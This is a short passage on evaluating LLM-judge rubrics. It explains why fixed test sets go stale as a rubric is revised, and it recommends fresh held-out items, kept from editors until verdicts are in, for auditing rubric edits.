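The test set also becomes outdated as the rubric improves. *PromptOps* describes test cases and prompts as coupled, because newly found failures lead to a revised prompt, which then exposes other failures. After a few rounds, the old items mostly contain problems that the rubric already handles.

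A fixed set is still the right tool for detecting a change in the judge model. Auditing a rubric edit requires a second set, drawn fresh from recent traffic for each audit and kept from the editors until the verdicts are in. The owner can then share the items with the editors and anyone who wants to rerun the audit.
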